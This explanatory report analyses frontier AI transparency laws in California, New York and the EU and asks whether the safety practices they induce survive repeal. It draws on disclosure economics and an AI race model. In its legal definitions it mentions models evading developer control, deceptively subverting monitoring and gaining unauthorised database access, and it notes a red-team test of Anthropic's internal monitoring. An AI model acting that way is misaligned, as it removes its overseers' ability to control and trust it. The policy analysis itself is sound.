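# Lasting effects of mandatory transparency rules for frontier AI developers when regulation changes

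## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and under which laws?

Mandatory transparency rules for frontier AI require the companies training the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government body how they handle the risk of large-scale harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first such law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The rules in California, New York and the EU rely on plans that companies write, publish in part and must follow, and on reports of certain incidents. None of the three requires a government to approve a model as safe before its release.

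These duties matter only if they change what developers do. "Risk-taking" here means a developer's choices that raise the chance of serious harm, such as releasing, testing or internally using a model with weaker safeguards. A "regime change" is a tightening or loosening of the surrounding regulation, whether by statute, agency decision, court ruling or non-enforcement. A "durable effect" is a change in risk-taking that continues after a legislature, agency or court has weakened, suspended, overridden or replaced the duty that caused it.

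A rule and the behaviour it caused can last for different lengths of time. SB 53 could stay in the California code for twenty years while attorneys general brought no cases and developers let their safeguards weaken. Or Congress could override the law next year, and a developer might keep running the same pre-release tests because its staff and customers had come to expect them. In either case, continued publication is weak evidence that the behaviour has lasted, since a company can keep posting a safety document every year while lowering the safeguards it describes.

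Voluntary disclosure before the law also makes the law's lasting effect harder to identify. The findings in the enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), state that the major developers had already made publishing safety plans an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. If a company that published a plan voluntarily in 2024 still publishes one after a repeal, the law may not be the reason.

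### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter version, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that his signing statement offered the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the law's design as a response to the risk that regulating too early may entrench the wrong policy while waiting too long leaves people exposed. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and leaves government bodies to verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part, since the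 statute gives no state body the power to inspect a developer or test a model, and Ziosi concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The California Legislature defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes.

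The law's subject is "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the phrase sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
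- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks that come from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harms that affect one person at a time, such as a suicide in which a chatbot played a part.

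The central document is the safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute). A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with it, and publish it conspicuously on its website. The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The other required subjects are industry standards, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance.

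Legislators specified the subjects a framework must cover but let companies decide the content. No clause sets a capability threshold, names a test or prescribes a safeguard. The law differs from a voluntary plan mainly because it requires large developers to "comply with" their own published frameworks, so departing from one is a violation. The weakness is that a developer can limit what it must comply with by promising little in its framework.

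The law also lets a company change its framework after publishing it. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of making a material change it must publish the new version with a justification. This publication duty also covers changes that loosen the safeguards. No official has to approve a change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. Outsiders get a dated record of what changed and the company's stated reason.

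Frontier developers must publish a transparency report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, at or before release. Smaller frontier developers need only include a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a section in a system card, the technical document that many already issue with a model.

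Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a new model in its own research for months before it must publish a transparency report. Separately, the law requires a large frontier developer to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's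 public records law. The public can read in a company's framework how it says it manages internal use, but cannot see what its assessments found.

Incident reports are confidential in the same way. The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
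- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

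These definitions set a high bar for reporting. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not meet the first definition if nobody was hurt. Ziosi mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. If such an intrusion caused no injury and less than catastrophic damage, it would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer as described in the fourth definition. The same report says that one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

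From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. The statute does not require the office to publish these reports, although a lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), describes them as publications.

The ban on false statements extends beyond the required documents and is worded broadly enough to cover an interview or a blog post. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

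The whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code and cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for making disclosures, or use contracts to prevent them from doing so, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act. The protections apply to disclosures made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to disclosures made to journalists. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a disclosure, and report disclosures to its officers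 and directors each quarter, excluding any whom the disclosure accuses. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

Penalties are modest. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and the amount depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that omits a required transparency or incident report breaks the law but does not face this fine. An employee can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee has shown that their disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the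 disclosure.

Legislators also planned for some changes in regulation. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stands. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, and it must withdraw the designation if that stops being true. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule but fails to meet it violates California law.

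### New York's RAISE Act

According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after negotiations that brought it much closer to California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it. The computing and revenue thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of incident, the ten subjects of the framework and the contents of the transparency report all match California's, often word for word. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it, a small difference that could matter to a court.

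The larger differences concern the regulator. New York assigns the law to a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. They still send confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months, but need DIGIT's agreement to follow another schedule. DIGIT may share those summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. If it accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, developers must send it copies of their federal filings, a condition that California does not impose.

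Large frontier developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the registration every two years, name the owners of 5 per cent or more if they are privately held, and pay a share of the office's costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California has no such levy. DIGIT can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without a new statute, and a later superintendent could reverse such rules just as easily.

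The amended act has no whistleblower section, and legislators dropped the original bill's requirement to retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState. The act also appears to contain a drafting error. The clause that exempts internal-use assessments from public records requests refers to section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Since the act elsewhere describes the submissions as confidential, a court would probably read the exemption as covering them.

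The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only large frontier developers face these penalties, and only the Attorney General can sue to impose them. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open, ahead of the law's start date, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's statute does not provide for a similar outside reviewer.

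### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

European legislators designed the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) around products, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes its treatment of general-purpose AI as a special carve-out, since such a model is closer to a service. The heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue test. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models. The Act thus requires risk management directly, while California requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it.

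Under the EU AI Act, most disclosures go to the regulator. Providers keep technical documentation that the AI Office can demand. The main document they must publish is a summary of their training content, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. Companies can sign it voluntarily and rely on it to show that they comply. Those that decline, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, with its evaluations and the reasons for judging its risk acceptable. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material. The Code also calls for independent external evaluation of models,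 with some exceptions, such as models similar to one already shown to be safe.

Its incident deadlines run from two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, must be reported within five days even if no one is injured, so a theft that falls outside California's definition would be reportable in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to impose them. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither state gave its officials a comparable power over a registered developer's model.

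### What the public sees and what only a regulator sees

The American state laws require more disclosure to the public, and the EU requires more to the regulator. In California, anyone can read a large developer's whole framework, subject to redactions, along with its justification for each material change and a summary of the risk assessments for each released model. In the EU, the public may get only summaries, while the AI Office holds the full framework and the detailed model reports. Detailed reports on internal use and incidents go to officials in all of these jurisdictions. The difference in public access matters when the rules change, because nobody can recall a framework that thousands of people have downloaded, but confidential reports may stop arriving once the duty to send them lapses.

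Despite these differences, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, judges mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the converging state requirements could become a de facto national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects that many developers will probably comply with the strictest common standard, which would help bring this about. If they do, repealing one state's law would change little as long as another state kept its version.

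These laws impose six kinds of duty. In the last column, "California" means the Business and Professions Code unless otherwise noted, and "New York" means the General Business Law.

| Duty | Audience | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Legal source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The public in California and New York; the AI Office in the EU, with summaries for the public in some cases | Status as a large frontier developer; review every year; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million. EU: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | California § 22757.12(a)–(b); New York § 1421(1)–(2); EU AI Act Art. 55 and Code of Practice |
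| Transparency report | The public in the two states; the AI Office receives the EU's fuller model report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | As above; in the two states, for large developers only | California § 22757.12(c); New York § 1421(3); EU Code of Practice |
| Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services (California) or DIGIT (New York), in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | As above for the two states | California § 22757.12(d); New York § 1422(2) |
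| Incident report | The same state offices, in confidence; the AI Office in the EU | A critical safety incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. EU Code: 2 to 15 days | As above; in the two states, for large developers only | California § 22757.13(c); New York § 1422(3); EU AI Act Art. 55 and Code of Practice |
| Independent audit | No audit duty in California or New York, where the public learns only how far outside evaluators took part | Release of a model, for that disclosure | As for the transparency report | Audit: Illinois SB 315. Disclosure: California § 22757.12(c)(2)(C); New York § 1421(3)(b)(iii) |
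| Whistleblower protection | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | An employee's reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation | No fixed fine; the employee can sue for an injunction and attorney's fees | California Labor Code § 1107.1; no section in the RAISE Act; EU AI Act Art. 87 |

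## How can a disclosure duty change risk-taking, and why might the change last?

Economic theory gives a reason to think that disclosure laws like California's SB 53 are unnecessary. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. His customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that he has counted them. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have charged more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, his best choice is to state the true number.

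Economists call this result unraveling. Suppose two developers sell models that would be worth $100 and $60 to a buyer who knew how safe each one was. If neither discloses, the buyer can't tell them apart and pays the average, $80, for either. The safer developer can earn $20 more by publishing its test results, and once it does, the buyer can infer the other model's quality from its developer's silence. With many sellers, the price of any silent group is an average, so the best seller in the group always gains by disclosing, and sellers disclose in order from best to worst. Grossman's proof also covers the seller with the strongest motive to mislead, a monopolist whose customers will never buy again.

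Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can withhold but not misreport them. He discloses everything, provided that communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom then considers a buyer who can absorb only a few items, which lets the salesman report the most favourable ones and withhold the rest. Similarly, a developer with forty safety evaluations, whose readers will look at only five, could publish its best five without saying anything false.

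Both results depend on sellers telling the truth. Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that compels disclosure. Unraveling requires the first and, when disclosure is free, makes the second redundant. SB 53 contains both, so its ban on materially false statements could support voluntary disclosure even if the publication duties lapsed. The ban helps most with claims that somebody can check. Nobody can check Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its safeguards are "robust" is similarly hard to check, but a claim that an outside team tested a particular model for two weeks before release could be shown to be false.

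### Where unraveling fails for frontier AI

Before the law, some developers published safety plans and others published little, which is not what the theory of unraveling predicts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unraveling and reviews what happens when they fail. Four of the assumptions are that disclosure is free, sellers fully know their own quality, buyers will pay something for any improvement, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

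For catastrophic risk, the assumption about what buyers will pay is probably the most doubtful. A company that buys a coding assistant gets better code from a better model, but almost nothing from a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. If buyers will not pay for that kind of safety, the safest developer has little to gain from proving it. A law can require information that developers might not volunteer, but that information will not sway customers who do not care about it, so any effect has to come largely through people other than customers.

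The cost of disclosure is a weaker argument for making it mandatory. Dranove and Jin report that when disclosure is expensive, only sellers above a certain level of quality disclose. They also cite a proof that if cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose, a mandate makes society spend more on producing the information than it gains from it.

A more serious problem is that sellers in the basic theory already know how good their product is, while a developer learns how dangerous a model is only by testing it, which takes money and time. A duty to publish the results can discourage that testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. SB 53 reduces this incentive by holding large developers to the assessments in their frameworks, but a developer that fears a bad result can still choose to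 test less thoroughly.

Bad news about one product can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers all kept quiet about long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the information would have reduced demand for every brand. Similarly, a frontier developer that proved its model was the least likely to help with a biological attack would have to explain how likely other developers' models were to help. Every developer might therefore prefer silence, and a disclosure rule that applies to all of them removes that option.

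Grossman allows for one case in which mandatory disclosure helps. A buyer who wants a few specific facts can ask for them, but someone buying a house may not know which of thousands of possible defects to ask about. Readers of AI safety plans are more like the house buyer. California and New York have in effect written the questions for them by listing the subjects a framework must cover. These lists also help meet Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect withholding, because a reader who knows that a framework must cover the theft of unreleased model weights will notice if it doesn't.

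Grossman also warns that a duty to disclose every material fact can backfire. Sellers who fear a lawsuit over any omission disclose so much that buyers can no longer tell good sellers from bad. A narrow duty, according to Dranove and Jin, can instead lead a seller to invest in the one dimension of quality it must report and cut back on the others. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a developer could comply by moving safety staff away from harms that affect one user at a time.

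### How information turns into safer behaviour

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour through a series of steps that *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls an "action cycle". A rule compels a company to release new information. Users notice and weigh it, and some of them act differently. The company notices and weighs the change in their behaviour, then responds. The cycle can break at any of these steps, so a law can make information public without changing how the company behaves.

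Even a complete cycle may not achieve the rule's purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure systems that only change behaviour from those that also achieve their policy goals. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without reducing heart disease. The equivalent in AI would be customers favouring the developer with the longest safety framework, and developers responding by writing longer ones.

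Their main claim is that disclosure changes behavior only when both users and companies make the information part of their routines. Users must find it useful for their own goals, get it when and where they make decisions, and understand it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The company must care about users' response, be able to detect it, and be able to act on it. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years cannot quickly respond to a fall in sales caused by a poor safety rating. AI developers release models far more often, so they are more likely to lack a signal from users than to respond too slowly.

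Dalley (2006) observes in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure* that, outside finance, it is often unclear how a disclosure scheme should work. The criticism also applies to the frontier AI laws, which do not specify who should read the documents and act on them. Candidates include customers, investors, insurers, staff, rivals, regulators and courts.

Customers have the weakest reason to act on disclosures, though large ones could easily check them. A bank's procurement office, for example, already sends suppliers standard questions and could easily add one about the safety framework. Investors and insurers have more reason to read the disclosures, because an incident could lead to lawsuits, lost contracts or an order from the European Commission to withdraw a model. Insurers also reassess the risk each time a policy comes up for renewal, so they have a regular occasion to use the information.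 But an investor can lose no more than the investment, and an insurer no more than the policy limit, so both will ignore the part of a catastrophe that falls on people outside the company.

Staff can tell better than any outside reader whether a published safeguard exists. Their ability to act on that knowledge depends on their alternatives. Fung and colleagues find that workplace labels on hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their conditions. AI researchers with scarce skills can resign more easily, and a company that depends on them will notice if they do.

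Regulators and courts can act on disclosed information without waiting for a market to respond. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that departs from its own framework, and courts may eventually treat published frameworks as evidence in suits for deception. Fung and colleagues describe a pure transparency system as one in which the company decides whether and how to change. The California and New York laws are hybrids because they also require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

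Some of the change may also come from inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who disclose their safety practices are more likely to adhere to them, and cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. An engineer who must write a paragraph on how the company monitors its internal models may discover that nobody is monitoring them, which is useful even if no outsider ever reads the paragraph.

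Companies also change their behaviour before disclosure begins. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions first became public, and food companies introduced healthier products well before the government required nutrition labels, according to Fung and colleagues. Part of SB 53's effect could therefore predate January 2026, and a comparison of behaviour before and after that date would then understate it. A developer that expects a repeal could also start relaxing its safeguards while the law is still in force.

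### When information makes a race more dangerous

Rivals also read a developer's disclosures, and their response may raise risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

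A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because cutting safety from 1 to 0 adds at most one point to a team's score.

A simple case with two teams and e = 1 shows the danger of knowing a rival's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below 0.2. That gives it almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the winner takes few precautions when everyone knows that the race is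 close.

If teams know only their own capability, they cut safety when they are weak, because a weak team needs the extra points. If they know nobody's capability, even their own, all of them choose the same middling or high level. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster for three sets of conditions:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
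| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. Much of that conclusion depends on the case where teams do not know their own capability. They defended this assumption in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly, so a disclosure law would take them from knowing their own capability to knowing everyone's. The model gives mixed results for this change, which affects the risk less than the number of competitors does. Disclosure raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent between two bitter rivals, lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent when they are less hostile and skill matters less, and makes almost no difference among five teams.

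The model covers a single race with one winner, and its percentages are not forecasts. It is more useful for showing that capability and safeguards are separate things to disclose. All three columns concern what teams know about capability. None covers teams that can show one another their precautions or that have to keep to them. If a rule held both teams to full safety, the more capable one would still win and the risk would be zero. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements of this kind as a way out of the race. Such an agreement needs some way to check who is keeping it, which published safeguards could partly provide.

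Disclosure could also weaken safety practices, because a developer that sees a rival shorten its tests has a new reason to shorten its own. Charnock and colleagues instead expect developers to improve their practices to look best in class when competitors publicly demonstrate better ones. Which response prevails probably depends on whether anything stops a developer from lowering its published standard. SB 53 does little to prevent this, since a company may loosen its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

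A duty to disclose capabilities has a limited effect because companies often disclose them voluntarily. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews earlier research on patent races, which found that a firm may announce progress to signal strength or to persuade cautious rivals to give up. In the paper's model, where firms can hide a success, knowledge spills over to the rival only if one firm succeeds early in the race, and after that the leader keeps quiet. A public duty to report capabilities would therefore matter most late in a close race, when the leader would rather say nothing and when, according to the Armstrong model, the news could do the most harm.

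The state laws mostly avoid this problem. Under them, developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, and by then rivals can test it themselves. Developers report on models still in internal use to a state office in confidence. Charnock and colleagues support this division, warning that competitors could speed up if they learned of a large shift of computing power to internal research. They propose that developers give such figures to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

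Publishing information about safeguards can also help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts work by Shapiro and Siegel on when governments should publish information that terrorists could use. They found that the effect on security depends on how likely the attackers are to know the information already, and on whether openness helps the government find and fix weaknesses. Openness can help in this way without full publication. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic needed to show those systems only to a competent tester. The public can learn that a safeguard exists, who tested it and how well it performed, without learning how to get round it.

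### A simple model of what survives repeal

Whether a company keeps a new safety practice after the law ends depends on what the practice costs to start, what it costs to continue and how much the company benefits from it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Setting up the practice costs F once, and running it costs c a year. The company gains a benefit of b a year, for example from avoiding accidents or attracting customers who value the practice. While the law is in force, a company without the practice faces an expected penalty of p a year.

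At a discount rate of r, spending F today is equivalent to paying rF every year for ever. The company therefore adopts the practice under the law if

b + p − c > rF.

After a repeal, p disappears. The company has already spent F and cannot get it back, so F no longer affects the decision. It keeps the practice if

b > c.

Take F = 50, r = 10 per cent, c = 8 and p = 8, so that rF is 5. A practice with b = 10 is not worth starting without the law, because 10 − 8 = 2 is less than 5. The law raises the left side to 10 and the company adopts it. After repeal the practice still brings in 2 a year more than it costs, and the company keeps it. With b = 6, the company also adopts under the law, since 6 + 8 − 8 = 6 is more than 5. But once the penalty has gone, the practice loses 2 a year and the company drops it. These are the outcomes for every value of b:

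| Yearly benefit b | Without any law | Under the law | After repeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 13 | Adopts | Adopts | Keeps |
| 8 to 13 | Does not adopt | Adopts | Keeps |
| 5 to 8 | Does not adopt | Adopts | Drops |
| Below 5 | Does not adopt | Does not adopt | Nothing to drop |

The law has a lasting effect only on practices with a benefit between 8 and 13. Above 13, the company would have adopted the practice anyway, which may describe the developers that published safety plans before SB 53. The width of this range is rF, so a temporary law has the most lasting influence on practices that are expensive to start and cheap to run. Building a secure system for storing model weights may be one such practice, but paying a new team of outside experts to test each new model probably isn't.

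The penalty needed to secure adoption also differs, since p must exceed 3 when b = 10 and 7 when b = 6. The practices most likely to last are thus the ones that a weak law can bring about. California's law, SB 53, may still be too weak if fines are the only penalty. Suppose the figures are in millions of dollars. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, an expected penalty of 8 would require eight certain fines a year. In the EU, where the maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, a chance of just under 3 per cent a year of paying that maximum would be enough. For SB 53 to change an expensive practice, most of p has to come from lost reputation, resignations or lost contracts.

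So far the company has treated the law as permanent. If it expects a repeal, the law has less effect on its choices even before the repeal happens. With the same numbers, the practice with b = 10 is worth setting up only if the company expects the law to last at least about five years, and the practice with b = 6 only if it expects at least about nineteen. A company that thought Congress would override the law in two years would adopt neither. It might publish a framework that describes what it was already doing and wait for the override.

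Running costs can also rise, and probably will in a race. The largest cost of a safety test may be the delay to a release, which grows as models earn more and rivals get closer. If a new model would add a tenth to the revenue of a company taking in $10 billion a year, one month's delay costs about $83 million. Suppose c rises from 8 to 12 in the example. The company now keeps the practice with b = 10 only while the law is in force, because b + p is 18 but b alone is 10. If c reaches 20, the company drops the practice even with the law in force and accepts the penalty. Publication stays cheap throughout, so it can continue after the company drops the costly practices it described.

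A company may also have to pay F more than once, because tests for AI models become less useful over time. Charnock and colleagues note that two benchmarks they recommend for tracking automated AI research may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score so highly that the results say little. If the law is no longer in force when a company's tests become useless, the company faces the same choice as one that was never under the law, and with b below 13 it will not pay for new tests. The effect of the original investment therefore lasts only as long as the tests remain useful, unless the years under the law have changed b or c.

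The same analysis applies to a stricter replacement law. A developer that already documents its tests would pay less to prepare for compulsory audits, so the earlier duty lowers F for the later one. But if the new law prescribes a different test, some of the old spending is wasted.

### What could keep a practice going

Sunk investment and the routines that grow around it can help a change last. Once engineers have automated a test and managers have put it on the release checklist, running it takes less effort, so c falls. To remove it, somebody has to propose, under their own name, that the company become less careful. This channel is strongest for practices that take little effort and that nobody has a pressing reason to revisit. It gives little protection to a test that holds up important releases, because somebody will reconsider the test each time.

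Users who rely on the information raise b and may restore unraveling. Before a law, few readers expect a safety report, so they infer nothing from its absence. After several years of reports in a standard form, they notice a gap and can ask what the company is hiding. A company may hesitate to begin voluntary disclosure for the same reason. Dranove and Jin mention that a seller with good results today may fear having to disclose worse ones later. A law makes every company start despite any such hesitation, and repealing it does not erase what readers have come to expect. The developer can still defend its silence by saying that the law no longer requires a report, an excuse that is more convincing if its rivals stop at the same time. This channel also depends on readers acting on what they read, so it will be weak wherever the action cycle was already broken.

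Contracts can replace the legal penalty with a private one. A government department or a bank might require its AI supplier to maintain a safety framework and report incidents for the length of an agreement. The supplier would still be bound if the statute were repealed, unless the contract only required it to comply with the law in force. When the contract expires, the requirement will be renewed only if the customer values it enough to insist on it.

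Duties in other jurisdictions may be the strongest of these forces while they last. A company needs much less pressure to keep a practice than to start it. In the example with b = 6, the company would adopt the practice only if the expected penalty exceeded 7, but after repeal a remaining penalty of just over 2 would be enough to make the company keep it. A surviving New York or EU duty could impose a penalty that large. That duty would preserve the practice elsewhere only if the company cannot or will not limit it to one market, which is likely for a test on a model it sells everywhere but less likely for a report it can send to only one regulator. Since the effect depends on another rule, it would also disappear if Congress or a court removed several state laws together.

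The public record remains after all the disclosure duties end. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosures create a verifiable record that outsiders can use to judge later claims and practices. General laws on fraud and deceptive business practices would still apply if SB 53 were repealed, so a developer that kept advertising its old framework while ignoring it could still face legal action. It could avoid most of that risk by withdrawing the framework or replacing it with a vaguer one. A journalist, customer or former employee could still use the old version to show exactly what had changed, but only for practices the company had described in enough detail to compare.

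## What did disclosure rules do to safety and pollution in other industries?

Companies in other industries have faced disclosure rules for decades, and economists have measured how they responded. In the better-designed studies, the harm that a rule targeted usually fell by 8 to 17 per cent, and by more for drinking water. Few of the studies examined whether the reduction lasted.

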